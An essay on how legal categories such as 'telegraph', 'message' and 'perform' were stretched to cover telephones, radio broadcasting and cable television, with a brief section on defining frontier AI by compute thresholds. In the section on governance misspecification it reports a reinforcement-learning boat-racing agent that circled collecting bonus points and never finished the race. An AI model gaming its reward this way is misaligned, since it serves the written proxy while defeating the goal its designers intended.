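# How old legal categories are stretched over new technologies, and what that means for defining frontier AI

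## How a legal category comes to cover a technology it did not foresee

A law that governs a technology has to define it, and the definition stays in force while the technology changes. Eventually someone builds a device the drafters did not foresee, and a judge, an official or a legislature must decide whether the existing definition covers it. This has happened with radio, cable television, video games, streaming and internet access. It is happening again with artificial intelligence, as legislators define systems that change from year to year.

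Stretching a legal category means applying it, without changing its text, to a technology its drafters did not foresee. An English case of 1880 about whether a telephone was a telegraph shows how this works, and the evidence on both sides survives.

### The telephone as a telegraph

At the end of the 1860s the British state bought out the country's private telegraph companies. To protect the revenue, the UK Parliament's *Telegraph Act 1869* gave the Postmaster General, the minister in charge of the Post Office, the exclusive privilege of transmitting telegrams within the United Kingdom. A telegram meant any message or other communication sent by a telegraph, so the scope of the monopoly depended on what counted as a telegraph. The *Telegraph Act 1863* had defined a telegraph as a wire "used for the Purpose of Telegraphic Communication", along with its casing and connected apparatus. The 1869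 Act kept that meaning and added "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals".

Alexander Graham Bell's telephone reached Britain in 1876, and the Post Office first tried to have the law reworded to cover it. A bill of 1878 would have extended the definition of "telegraph" to apparatus that sent messages "by the aid of electricity, magnetism, or any other like agency", according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. On 9 August 1878, Hansard records, one MP objected that the clause would give the Post Office every telegraphic invention "now existing or in prospect". The Postmaster General, Lord John Manners, dropped the clause that day to get the rest of the bill through. The Edison Telephone Company of London then opened an exchange, and the Post Office asked a court for an injunction on the ground that the 1869 definition had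 always covered telephones.

The company answered with sworn statements from some of the country's best-known physicists, which survive in the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *Edison Microfilm Reel 056* (1987). One was Sir William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. The Post Office had quoted his encyclopaedia article on the telegraph against him. He swore that when he wrote its "exceedingly general" definition he had no idea that a telegraph wire could ever carry speech, and that nobody involved in the legislation did either. John Tyndall of the Royal Institution said that the step from earlier science to the telegraph was one of degree, while the step from the telegraph to the telephone was "a difference of kind".

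John Ambrose Fleming, then an examiner in physics at the University of London, explained how the telephone differed from the telegraph. Telegraphy required an agreed code and a skilled operator at each end to translate into and out of it. A telephone needed neither, and Fleming called Edison's instrument "only a complicated form of speaking trumpet". He also argued that the Post Office's case was too broad. Its witness William Preece had borrowed Thomson's description of telegraphy as the exchange of ideas between two intelligent beings by means of "dead matter". Fleming replied that air is dead matter too, so ordinary speech would count as telegraphy. George Gabriel Stokes, the Cambridge mathematician, likewise warned that a word wide enough for both instruments would have to cover anything ever invented that conveyed information by electricity along a wire.

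One of the company's own statements did not fit well with this. Robert Symington, an electrical engineer, had run an exchange in Glasgow since the mid-1870s on which subscribers sent each other messages with a telegraph that pointed to letters on a dial. The Edison company in Glasgow bought the exchange in 1879 and replaced the dials with telephones. Symington swore that the system otherwise worked as before. The telephones relied on different physics, but subscribers were still paying to be connected to one another by wire.

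The Exchequer Division of the High Court heard *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* from 29 November 1880 and gave judgment on 20 December. Mr Justice Stephen accepted that nobody in 1869 had meant to refer to telephones, but held that Parliament had chosen "language embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity". He also argued from purpose. The 1863 Act gave companies power to open streets, lay wires and put up posts, and "absurd consequences would follow" if those powers and duties depended on the means used to convey the information. He rejected the comparison with a speaking trumpet too. The Spectator reported that week that he had distinguished an instrument that carries sound from one that uses electricity to repeat it at the far end. Sound itself would arrive after a noticeable delay that grew with distance, and there was no such delay over a telephone.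 The court concluded that "the telephone is a telegraph", in words a minister later read to the Commons.

The physicists Thomson and Tyndall were probably right about what "telegraph" meant to the people who built them, but Stephen was interpreting a statutory definition, which replaces the ordinary meaning. This one mentioned neither codes nor operators. His argument from purpose is weaker than his argument from the text. A telephone company needs to dig up streets as much as a telegraph company does, which is a good reason to give it the powers of the 1863 Act, but it does not follow that the state should own the business. Stokes's warning came true at once when, according to The Spectator, the judge said the words would cover electrical signalling without any wire, if that were possible.

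### Three routes by which a category changes

The telephone dispute involved all three of the usual ways a legal category comes to cover a new technology. A legislature can amend the text, and the Post Office sought an amendment in 1878 but abandoned the attempt. A court can read the existing text broadly, as the Exchequer Division did. A regulator, meaning an agency or ministry with power under a statute, can issue a rule or a licence, which is how the British state governed telephones in practice after the judgment.

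The 1869 Act exempted any telegram sent with the Postmaster General's written licence, so he could now set the terms for the whole industry. In a May 1884 debate recorded in Hansard, Edmund Dwyer Gray, an MP with an interest in the Irish Telephone Company, said that companies paid the Post Office 10 per cent of their gross receipts. He said that about two years earlier the Post Office had added a condition that they sell it telephones on demand, and that it had since granted 8 of 78 applications. Henry Fawcett, the Postmaster General, replied that he was a trustee for taxpayers who had spent £10 million on the telegraph monopoly, and that the new policy was meant to stop a private monopoly replacing the public one. Parliament had never debated these terms as a law about telephones.

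The routes differ in speed and in who is accountable for the result. Courts act only when someone sues, and they cannot add words to a statute, but a broad reading of one can later be applied to a very different technology. In 2002 the Court of Appeal applied the Edison judgment in a dispute over cloning and held that a cell made by nuclear replacement was an "embryo" under an Act whose definition assumed fertilisation.

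Regulators can act quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of certain advanced chips to China, and the chip designer Nvidia altered two products to fall just outside the rule. On 17 October 2023 the department announced a new rule that covered the altered chips, and it took effect in under a week. How far courts should defer to an agency that reclassifies something is a separate, contested question that dominates the legal history of internet access.

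Legislatures are usually slower, but only they can replace a statute. Nevada's 2011 statute on driverless cars defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature repealed the statute and wrote a narrower definition.

### Kinds of definition, and how they fail

A legislature writes a statutory definition into an act, and only another act can change it unless the first delegates that power. An agency or ministry issues a regulatory definition under power that a statute gives it. This difference partly explains why the Nevada definition, which was statutory, needed a repeal, while the chip rule, which was regulatory, needed a notice.

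Definitions also differ in how much they rely on technical features or on function. The 1863 definition of a telegraph relied mostly on a technical feature, the wire. The 1869 addition relied mostly on function, the sending of messages, though it still required the signals to be electric. Technical features are easier to check, but definitions based on function usually still apply when the equipment changes, and so they also cover equipment nobody had thought about.

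Many technical definitions are easy-to-measure proxies for what lawmakers care about. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving. The limit is over-inclusive, because it forbids some fast driving that is safe, and under-inclusive, because it permits some slow driving that is dangerous. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who used this example, thought such rules were often worth having despite these errors, because drivers and police can apply a number far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely.

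A numerical threshold works less well when people have a reason to design around it. Nvidia's altered chips technically complied with the 2022 rule but were still useful for training AI models. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the standard response of replacing each measure that stops working with a better one leaves regulators always trying to catch up.

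A definition that is too narrow can make a statute almost useless. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, the US Congress required makers of digital recording devices to pay royalties, on the assumption that digital audio tape would become a household technology. The Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, which ruled out hard drives. Less than six years later, the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable mp3 player that copied its music from a computer. A federal appeals court held that the Act did not apply. The judges recognised that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but said the text left them no choice.

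### Ideas from legal scholarship

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of why this keeps happening. He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the word covers bicycles or toy cars, and no dictionary will settle it. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture. He traced it to two limits on rule-makers. They do not know every combination of facts that the future will bring, and so they have not decided what they would want in cases they cannot imagine. Thomson's affidavit illustrates both limits. Parliament in 1869 had no view on who should own the telephone, because nobody there could picture one.

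In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian scholar of law and technology, distinguished four legal problems that technological change can cause. A new technology may call for a special law, leave people unsure how existing rules apply, make those rules cover too much or too little, or remove the reason for having them. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A court can settle uncertainty, as it did for the telephone, but it can do little about a rule whose words are clear and wrong, as the judges in the Rio case found.

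One proposed remedy is technology-neutral drafting, which means writing rules about functions or effects rather than particular devices. The recording Act is a strong argument for it, since a definition that included digital copies on any medium would have covered the Rio. The telephone is a typical counter-example. Purple Motes' *classifying communications services*, a blog post on the Edison judgment, accepts that the court read the statute reasonably and blames the statute. The post argues that because no one in 1869 had contemplated the telephone, nothing about telephones could have justified giving them to the Postmaster General. On this view, a neutral definition lets a legislature regulate an invention without having considered it. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is sceptical for a different reason, disputing the widespread belief that rapid technological change calls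 for equally rapid lawmaking.

The most recent of these ideas comes from *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by the Institute for Law & AI. It borrows from AI safety research, where a system is misspecified if the goal its designers wrote down differs from the one they intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for winning. The program learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the race. Governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule relies on a proxy and, as courts and officials apply it, fails to serve its purpose. The article recommends using fewer proxies, stating the purpose in the rule's text, reviewing rules regularly and updating them quickly.

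A rule can be ambiguous without being misspecified. Hart's park rule, for example, is ambiguous at the edges but may still serve its purpose well enough. Calling a rule misspecified requires saying what it was for, and people disagree about that. If the 1869 monopoly existed to protect revenue, then covering telephones served that purpose. Gray told the Commons that the monopoly's purpose was uniform service across the kingdom, and he asked why Manchester and Dublin should have telephones when Bristol and Cork could not.

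### Dating a misfit

Two measures can be used to compare cases. Time to misfit is the number of years from a definition's adoption to the first documented example it clearly misclassified. Time to repair is the number of years from that misfit to the change that fixed it.

The telephone shows how much the dates depend on judgment. Parliament adopted the wider definition in August 1869. If the misfit dates from 1878, when the Post Office doubted the wording enough to ask for a new one, the time to misfit is nine years, and the court repaired the definition about two years later. Gray would date the misfit from 1880, when judges applied the definition to an invention that he believed Parliament had deliberately left free. On that count the repair took decades, because the House of Lords was still applying the monopoly to telephone lines in *Postmaster General v National Telephone Co Ltd* in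 1909. A doubt is weaker evidence of misfit than a wrong answer, but the first count is preferable because it rests on something the Post Office did, while Gray's depends on agreeing with him about what Parliament wanted.

The later cases are not a representative sample, because each caused enough trouble to lead to a judgment, a rule or a new statute. Definitions that continued to fit left no such record, so an average of these dates would not show how long legal definitions usually last.

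### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and laws define this group differently. Developers train such a model by having computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers step by step. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is written as a power of ten, often with the label FLOP, for floating-point operations, so 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Legislators who want to regulate these models have three main ways to define them. A compute threshold covers a model once its training compute passes a set number, such as the European Union's 10^25 or the 10^26 that American rules have used. It uses training compute as a proxy for danger, much as a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit uses speed as a proxy for bad driving. A capability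 trigger imposes duties when a model can do a specified thing or reaches a certain level of performance, which is closer to what worries legislators but harder to measure. A use-based category attaches duties to the purpose or setting in which someone uses a system, such as hiring or medicine, regardless of the size or ability of the model inside it.

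## Radio under telegraph law

After the Edison judgment of 1880, British telegraph law had room for signals sent without a wire. Guglielmo Marconi was sending them within two decades. The earliest uses of radio suited telegraph law well because an operator on a ship tapped out a message in Morse code and an operator on shore took it down. *Documents of Canadian Broadcasting* (Bird, 1988) recounts that the Canadian government took up radio because icebergs kept damaging its underwater telegraph cables around the Gulf of St Lawrence.

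Broadcasting, which spread quickly after 1920, used the same equipment to send speech and music from one station to anybody with a receiver, and nobody replied. The laws in force were written for messages with a sender and an addressee. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia each had to decide whether those laws covered broadcasting and, if so, what officials could do about it.

### Britain

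The UK Parliament passed the Wireless Telegraphy Act in August 1904. Nobody could install or work wireless apparatus without a licence from the Postmaster General, who decided the licence's form, length and conditions. The Act kept the earlier Telegraph Acts' definition of a telegraph, and defined wireless telegraphy as communication by telegraph "without the aid of any wire" between the sending and receiving points. Mr Justice Starke quoted this definition in the High Court of Australia's *The King against Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935).

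In the Commons debate of 11 August 1904, recorded in Hansard, MPs worried mainly about inventors. They agreed that stations carrying only messages outside the Post Office monopoly should pay no rent or royalty. Another amendment mentioned the "effective control" that the Postmaster General was to keep over wireless telegraphy. Experimenters applied for licences individually. The Science Museum Group holds one, *Experimental Form 1 (Licence to use Wireless Telegraph)*, which the Post Office gave to Ernest Gledall in November 1905.

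When radio manufacturers asked to start broadcasting in 1922, the Post Office needed no new law. It declined to license many competing stations, and the manufacturers formed a single British Broadcasting Company, which it licensed instead. The company became a public corporation under a royal charter in 1927. Listeners needed a licence too, at ten shillings a year, and half the money went to the company. The conditions on listeners could be detailed. The Museum of Technology's *Wireless Telegraphy License 1923* concerns Francis Freeland, whose father had to apply for him because he was under 21. His aerial could be no more than 100 feet long, and he could not connect an oscillator directly to it between 9 and 11 in the evening.

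It was still unclear whether people who only listened needed a licence. Parliament settled this in 1925 with an act whose stated purpose was to explain the 1904 act. In the amended text, as Starke quoted it, apparatus was exempt from licensing only if it served some purpose other than "the transmission and reception of messages".

The 1904 Act was meant to be temporary, but Parliament renewed it periodically along with other expiring laws. The UK Parliament's *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1949* (1949) replaced it and required a licence for any station or apparatus. So for a generation British broadcasting depended on a minister's power to attach conditions to licences. That was convenient, but it also let the Post Office choose one broadcaster instead of fifty without asking Parliament for a broadcasting statute, much as it had with the telephone companies.

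### The United States

Congress passed the Radio Act on 13 August 1912, four months after the Titanic sank. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, says that Congress had radio telegraphy in mind, and the Act's rules support this. Stations had to give way to distress signals. Private stations could not use wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which Congress reserved for the government. A private station that interfered with a nearby naval or military station had to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour. Customs collectors helped enforce the rules.

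The Act required a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor, but Congress thought of it as a form of registration. *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923), decided by the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, quotes the House committee's report on the bill, which compared the licensing system to the one for documenting some 25,000 merchant ships. In October 1912 the Attorney General told the Secretary that the Act gave him no discretion over who got a licence.

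This caused little trouble until many stations were on the air. Stations that transmit at the same time on the same or nearby wavelengths can drown each other out. Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, at first put nearly all broadcasters of entertainment on one wavelength, 360 metres, and left them to divide the hours among themselves. In the magazine Radio Broadcast, he called the situation "simply intolerable" and said that his department had no adequate remedy until Congress acted.

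Intercity Radio, a telegraph company, brought the case that tested Hoover's powers. It had sent wireless telegrams between New York and other cities since January 1920. Its licence ran out in November 1921, and Hoover refused a new one because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with other stations. The Court of Appeals ruled against him on 5 February 1923. It noted that Congress had legislated for an "undeveloped state of the art" and had set out to minimise interference, not to prevent it. Hoover had to license any applicant who met the statutory conditions. He could choose only the wavelength, which had to be the one that would interfere least.

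Hoover carried on by assigning channels and dividing broadcasting hours, with the industry's agreement. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. v. United States* (1943), the country had almost 600 stations by November 1925, every channel was occupied, and 175 applications were waiting.

Zenith Radio Corporation, a manufacturer, then broke the agreement. Its licence let its station at Mount Prospect, Illinois, broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting outside those hours on a wavelength it was not licensed to use, and the government prosecuted. The licence, printed at the end of *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1926), is a form for ship and shore stations. It authorised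 Zenith to exchange messages with ships and required it to observe internationally agreed rates.

Judge Wilkerson found for Zenith on 16 April 1926. He reasoned that Congress had written its own regulations into the Act and had given the Secretary no power to add others. The Act said that a licence should state a station's hours, but he took this to refer to the fifteen minutes of silence near naval stations. Zenith had broken one of the Act's regulations on wavelength, but the penalty for that was $100, and prosecutors could not use the general offence, with its $500 fine and forfeiture of equipment, to punish the same conduct. He also noted that Congress had set no standard for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric, and thought that a law letting an official decide such things as he pleased might be unconstitutional.

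The ruling was narrower than its reputation suggests. It came in a criminal case, where a judge resolves ambiguity in the defendant's favour, and the Intercity court had said three years earlier that the Secretary had to name a wavelength. The Justice Department nevertheless took the broad view. In July 1926 the Acting Attorney General, William Donovan, advised that Hoover could not assign channels, fix hours, limit power or issue licences for a limited period, but Hoover still had to license everyone who applied.

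According to the Supreme Court's history, almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927. They used whatever frequencies they liked, and older stations changed frequency and raised their power at will, until "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard". Some broadcasters began claiming to own their wavelengths. On 8 December 1926, Congress passed a stopgap that limited the length of licences and made applicants give up any such claim.

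The U.S. Congress' *United States Radio Act of 1927* (1927), dated 23 February, replaced the 1912 Act. It provided for "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof", and created a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse an applicant. The test was whether a licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a vague standard but the kind Judge Wilkerson had looked for. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) reported that it had taken over a condition "almost hopelessly involved". Its new licences took effect on 15 June 1927. Seven years later, the U.S. Congress' *The Communications Act of 1934* (1934) put wire and radio communication under one agency, the Federal Communications Commission.

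### A power to license and a duty to license

In both countries, the trouble came from the powers officials had over radio, not from its definition. The 1912 Act covered telephony as well as telegraphy, and nobody in the Zenith case disputed that a broadcaster needed a licence. Both laws put broadcasting in the same category but gave officials very different powers over it. The Postmaster General could refuse a licence or set his own conditions for granting one. The Secretary of Commerce had to issue a licence and could not add to the conditions in the Act.

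The American drafters left the discretion out on purpose. They chose a register because they did not want an official to decide who could use the air, and a judge might have struck down a wide power with no standard attached. British courts had no written constitution to test the 1904 Act against. Britain had order but only one broadcaster, while the United States had hundreds of stations and about seven months of chaos.

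### Constitutions that mentioned telegraphs

In Canada and Australia, the question was whether the national parliament could regulate broadcasting at all. Both constitutions divide power between the national parliament and the provinces or states, and both had assigned telegraphs to the national parliament before broadcasting existed.

The British North America Act of 1867 gave the provinces control of local works but kept for the Canadian Parliament "Telegraphs, and other works and undertakings" that connect one province with another. Quebec argued that the broadcasting of the 1920s fell at least partly under provincial control. It admitted that a badly run transmitter could put Canada in breach of an international agreement on wavelengths, but said that a home receiver could not.

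The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, rejected this in February 1932. Bird reprints the decision, known as the Radio Reference. The judges began with the radiotelegraph convention that Canada and other countries had signed at Washington in 1927. Canada as a whole had to answer to the other signatories, they reasoned, so its national parliament had to be able to bind everyone in the country. They also held that broadcasting fell within the 1867 wording. An undertaking was an arrangement, not a physical thing, and could include both ends of a transmission, since a receiver is useless without a transmitter. People used "telegraph" for an instrument with a wire, but the Oxford Dictionary gave its original meaning as an apparatus for sending messages to a distance, usually by signs.

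The dictionary argument is the weakest part of the reasoning, because a word's oldest sense is poor evidence of what legislators meant by it in 1867, when telegraphs had wires. The argument about connecting provinces is better, because the Act had put railways, canals and telegraphs together on the ground that they crossed provincial borders, and radio waves cross them too. Prime Minister R. B. Bennett brought in a broadcasting bill within months of the decision. On 18 May 1932 he told the Commons that the air was a natural resource over which Canada had "complete jurisdiction" under the decision. The resulting act set up a national commission that could produce programmes and take over private stations.

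Australia's constitution, which took effect in 1901, made more allowance for new technology. Section 51(v) let the federal parliament make laws on "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". The *Wireless Telegraphy Act 1905* covered systems for sending and receiving "telegraphic messages" without a continuous metal connection, and a 1919 amendment added telephonic ones. On this basis the Postmaster-General's Department charged radio listeners for licences. By 1929 defendants were telling magistrates in Sydney and Melbourne that the department had no right to charge them. The department asked for advice, and in response the Australian Government Solicitor's *Opinion Number 1453* quoted a High Court judge who had said, well before broadcasting began, that the power over posts and telegraphs extended to wireless and to "any future discoveries of a like kind".

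The question reached the High Court through the case of Dulcie Williams of Sydney. On 26 September 1934 inspectors found a radio in her home receiving speech from the station 2KY. She had no licence, and a magistrate fined her one pound. Her barrister argued that post, telegraph and telephone let any member of the public exchange private messages with any other, and that broadcasting did not. The judges heard the case twice and upheld the conviction by five to one on 17 December 1935.

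Chief Justice Latham gave the fullest reasons for the majority. He said that telephony is the reproduction of sound at a distance, and that it remains telephony if many people listen in. He defined a message as a communication sent across a distance. Even a signal open to everyone could be a message, since anyone in sight could read the semaphore arms of the first telegraphs, and people still called what they sent a message. He interpreted "like services" by comparing functions rather than equipment, because the post office used horses and a power over the post was not a power over horses. The post, telegraph and telephone were all communication services, and so was broadcasting. He added that any newly discovered form of communication would also qualify.

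The judges in the majority disagreed on why the services were alike. Starke thought that what mattered was the means by which a service worked, a view Latham had rejected. Justices Rich and Evatt conceded that some broadcast material might not be a "message", but thought most of it was. Justice McTiernan mainly followed the Radio Reference.

Justice Dixon dissented on both the statute and the constitution. He read "message" in the 1905 Act as a communication from one definite person to another, because the Act was meant to regulate wireless that people used like the telegraph and telephone. He argued that a radio set merely extends its owner's hearing. Nobody would say that people at the back of a public meeting who hear a speaker through an amplifier are receiving messages, and a broadcast differs only in that its audience is not gathered in one place. Latham's semaphore example does not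 really answer this, because semaphore signals were meant for the next station even if passers-by could read them.

On the constitution, Dixon accepted that "other like services" could include inventions nobody had imagined in 1900, but he thought they had to let an individual originate a message and have it delivered. The majority had stretched the words "telephonic" and "service" separately, then combined them to cover "a quite different thing".

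The disagreement is about how generally to describe a telephone. Broadcasting is like a telephone if a telephone is a way of carrying sound over a distance, but not if it is a way for two people to talk. Nothing in the text settles the choice. Dixon seems right about the 1905 Act, which the federal parliament could have amended quickly. The majority has the stronger argument about the constitution, which only a national referendum can change, and whose drafters added "other like services" because they expected new services they could not foresee. Dixon's view would not necessarily have left radio unregulated, since he suggested that the power over trade between the states might support a new statute. Lillingston (2015) calls the case obscure and points out that federal control of Australian broadcasting, including the national broadcasters ABC and SBS, has rested on it.

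### The dates

| Country and text | Adopted | First clear misfit | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Wireless Telegraphy Act | August 1904 | By 1925: doubt whether it covered people who only listened | 1925, by Parliament |
| United States: Radio Act | August 1912 | February 1923: Intercity judgment | February 1927, by Congress |
| Canada: "Telegraphs" in the constitution | 1867 | 1931: Quebec disputes federal control in the courts | February 1932, by the Privy Council |
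| Australia: "other like services" in the constitution | 1900 | By 1929: listeners challenge prosecutions | December 1935, by the High Court |

On these dates the time to misfit was about 21 years in Britain, 10 in the United States, 64 in Canada and 29 in Australia. Only the American misfit was a wrong result. The other three were doubts that a court or legislature resolved in the government's favour. February 1923 is a cautious date for the American misfit, because Hoover had refused Intercity its licence more than a year earlier on the grounds that no wavelength was free. The American repair took four years, even though the minister in charge had been asking in print for a new law. The British repair came quickly, perhaps because the Post Office wanted only a few words changed.

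## Television and cable under radio and copyright law

Broadcast television fitted easily into American communications law. The Communications Act of 1934 defined radio communication to include "signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds", so a station that sent moving pictures through the air was a radio station and needed the same sort of licence as one that sent music. The drafters needed little foresight to include pictures, because experimenters had been transmitting crude television since the late 1920s. When commercial television began in 1941, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed it under the existing text.

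In 1935, the High Court of Australia read the constitutional phrase "other like services" broadly enough to cover radio, and in *Jones v Commonwealth (No 1 & 2)* (1965) it extended that reading to television. The constitution did not mention pictures, but after the 1935 reading, adding them to broadcasts made very little difference.

### Neither broadcaster nor common carrier

Cable television began as a way to bring broadcasts to hilly areas where rooftop antennas picked up little. A company would put a tall antenna on a hill, amplify the signals and send them by wire to homes that paid a monthly fee. The industry called this community antenna television. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Southwestern Cable Co.* (1968), the first commercial system opened in 1950, and by 1959 about 550 systems served between 1.5 and 2 million people.

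The 1934 Act had two main categories. Broadcasters needed licences and had to serve the public interest. Common carriers, such as telephone companies, had to carry anybody's messages on regulated terms. A cable company sent nothing over the air to the public, and its customers chose none of what it transmitted, so it fitted neither category. The FCC reached that conclusion in 1959 after a long investigation. It said Congress had not given it authority over every business connected to communications. Broadcasters complained that cable hurt local stations, but the FCC said it could not tell where the harm occurred. It asked Congress for a law. The Senate debated a bill but sent it back to committee.

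Cable systems then began to bring in stations from distant cities, which competed with a town's own stations. In 1959 only 50 systems used microwave relays, which pass a signal from tower to tower, and none brought in a station from more than 300 miles away. By 1964, 250 systems used relays, and some brought in stations from more than 665 miles away.

The FCC extended its control over cable in stages. It started with the microwave companies that supplied cable systems, which it already regulated as common carriers. In 1965 it required cable systems that used microwave to carry local stations, and forbade them to show a local station's programmes within 15 days of the local broadcast. In 1966 it applied revised rules to all cable systems and barred them from bringing distant stations into the 100 largest television markets without its permission. Congress had not changed the relevant text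 since 1959. The FCC asked Congress to confirm the new policy, and a House committee approved a bill, but it never reached the floor.

The test case came from San Diego, the 54th largest television market. Midwest Television, which owned a station there, complained that Southwestern Cable and other companies were importing the signals of Los Angeles stations and splitting its audience. The FCC barred the companies from carrying those stations into new areas until it held hearings. The companies argued that the Act did not cover a business that had some features of a broadcaster and some of a common carrier, but not all the features of either.

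The Supreme Court disagreed on 10 June 1968. Justice Harlan began with the section that applied the Act to "all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio". The Act's definition of wire communication covered pictures and expressly included the "receipt, forwarding, and delivery" of communications, which is what a cable system does. He did not think the FCC's authority was limited to the two categories. Congress could not have foreseen cable in 1934, but it had given one agency broad powers because it expected the field to change. He gave the failed bills little weight, since courts should not discourage agencies from asking Congress for clarity.

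The section Harlan relied on did not state what the FCC's power over cable was for, so he tied that power to a duty the FCC undoubtedly had, to spread television service fairly among communities. The FCC could regulate cable as far as was "reasonably ancillary" to its responsibilities for television broadcasting, meaning as far as it needed to carry them out.

Harlan's reading of the definition is hard to fault. The ancillary power is more of a stretch, because it let an agency control one business because of its effect on another. The evidence of that effect was also disputed, and an FCC hearing examiner had concluded in October 1967 that permanent limits on the San Diego companies were unwarranted. Justice White agreed with the result but doubted that the general section conferred any power by itself. He would have relied on the provisions that let the FCC protect broadcasting from interference.

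### How far an ancillary power reaches

The FCC soon moved from protecting local stations to making cable companies behave more like them. In 1969 it required cable systems with 3,500 or more subscribers to produce or obtain programmes of their own. Midwest Video, a cable operator, challenged the rule. Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *United States v. Midwest Video Corp* (1972), but they did not agree on an opinion. Four of them, led by Justice Brennan, concluded that the FCC could use its power over cable to promote the goals of broadcasting policy as well as to prevent damage. Chief Justice Burger cast the fifth vote but warned that the rule strained the outer limits of the FCC's authority.

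The victory had no practical effect. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later pointed out that the FCC had never enforced the rule. The FCC repealed it in December 1974, having decided by then that it could not get good local programmes by ordering them.

In 1976 the FCC tried a different approach. Cable systems of the same size had to have room for 20 channels by 1986 and set aside up to four of them for the public, schools, local government and paying outsiders. The operator could not choose who used these channels or control what they showed, and had to provide one public channel free. Midwest Video sued again, and in 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court struck the rules down six to three. The majority reasoned that an operator that must carry all comers on fixed terms is a common carrier, and Congress had forbidden the FCC to treat broadcasters as common carriers. The FCC's power over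 cable came from its power over broadcasting, so the same restriction applied. Otherwise, Justice White wrote for the majority, that power would have no limit. According to the ruling's official summary, authority to impose such duties "must come specifically from Congress".

Cable operators escaped regulation in 1959 because they were not broadcasters, but in 1979 they escaped some regulation because the law had to treat them like broadcasters. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Midwest Video Corp* interprets the 1979 ruling as protecting the operators' journalistic freedom. Operators certainly had more of that freedom to protect by then, since many now made programmes and chose which distant stations to offer. The ruling restrained only the federal agency, so states and cities could still require public channels, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications'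 *Midwest Video Case* explains.

Congress finally gave cable its own category in the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984. The Act added a title on cable to the Communications Act and confirmed that operators needed a franchise, a permit usually granted by the city. Cities could require channels for the public, schools and local government, and larger systems had to lease some channels to outsiders. The Act barred regulators from treating a cable system as a common carrier for providing cable service. Congress defined a cable system to fit the industry of 1984. The definition excluded any facility that only retransmitted broadcast television, which was all that cable systems did in 1950 and what had started the dispute.

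### Whether a cable company performs

Copyright owners complained that cable companies were charging people to watch films without paying anyone for the films. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave owners the exclusive right to perform their works in public for profit, and its drafters had live theatre in mind. Courts had already stretched "perform" to cover radio stations, treating the station as the theatre and the listeners as the audience. A cable company was hard to classify because it relayed a station's broadcasts to the audience.

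The U.S. Supreme Court case *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968) concerned a cable company serving two West Virginia towns, Clarksburg and Fairmont, where about 13,000 of some 20,500 households subscribed. The company charged $3.75 to $5 a month to carry five stations from cities 52 to 82 miles away, and made no programmes. United Artists had licensed the stations to show its films, and several of the licences specifically prohibited cable carriage. The lower courts asked how much the company had done to bring about the viewing of the films, decided it had done a great deal, and found infringement.

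Justice Stewart asked what function the cable company served, not how much it contributed to viewing. A landlord who puts up a shared aerial and a factory that makes television sets also contribute a great deal to viewing, but nobody thinks they perform. He wrote, "Broadcasters perform. Viewers do not perform." A man who built an antenna on a hill and ran a cable to his own house would be a viewer, and so would neighbours who built one together. He reasoned that the cable company differed only in that a business owned the antenna. The Court ruled for the company by five votes to one, with three justices taking no part.

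On 17 June 1968, the Supreme Court held in Fortnightly v. United Artists that cable systems do not "perform" the programs they carry. A week earlier, it had held in the San Diego case, United States v. Southwestern Cable, that cable systems transmit. Midwest Video tried to use this inconsistency against the FCC in 1972, and Justice Brennan replied that an analogy drawn for copyright did not settle the FCC's powers. He was right, because the Communications Act of 1934 mentioned forwarding and delivery, while the Copyright Act of 1909 used only the word "perform".

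Justice Fortas, the lone dissenter, compared applying the 1909 Act to cable with "trying to repair a television set with a mallet". He would have followed a unanimous 1931 decision that a hotel performed music when it piped a radio broadcast to its rooms. He also objected to using function as the test. A television camera in a theatre serves the same function as a spectator's eye, he wrote, yet a station that televises a play surely performs it. As with Australian radio, the answer depended on how generally the judge described the machine. Fortas's rule was more predictable, though he admitted that it might not be ideal.

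The federal government had proposed a compromise under which cable companies would count as performing the programmes they carried, but would have an implied licence for nearby stations. Justice Stewart answered that this was a job for Congress. Congress had authorised work on a new copyright law in 1955. In 1967 the House passed a bill, but only after removing its clause on cable, because members thought a different committee should deal with communications.

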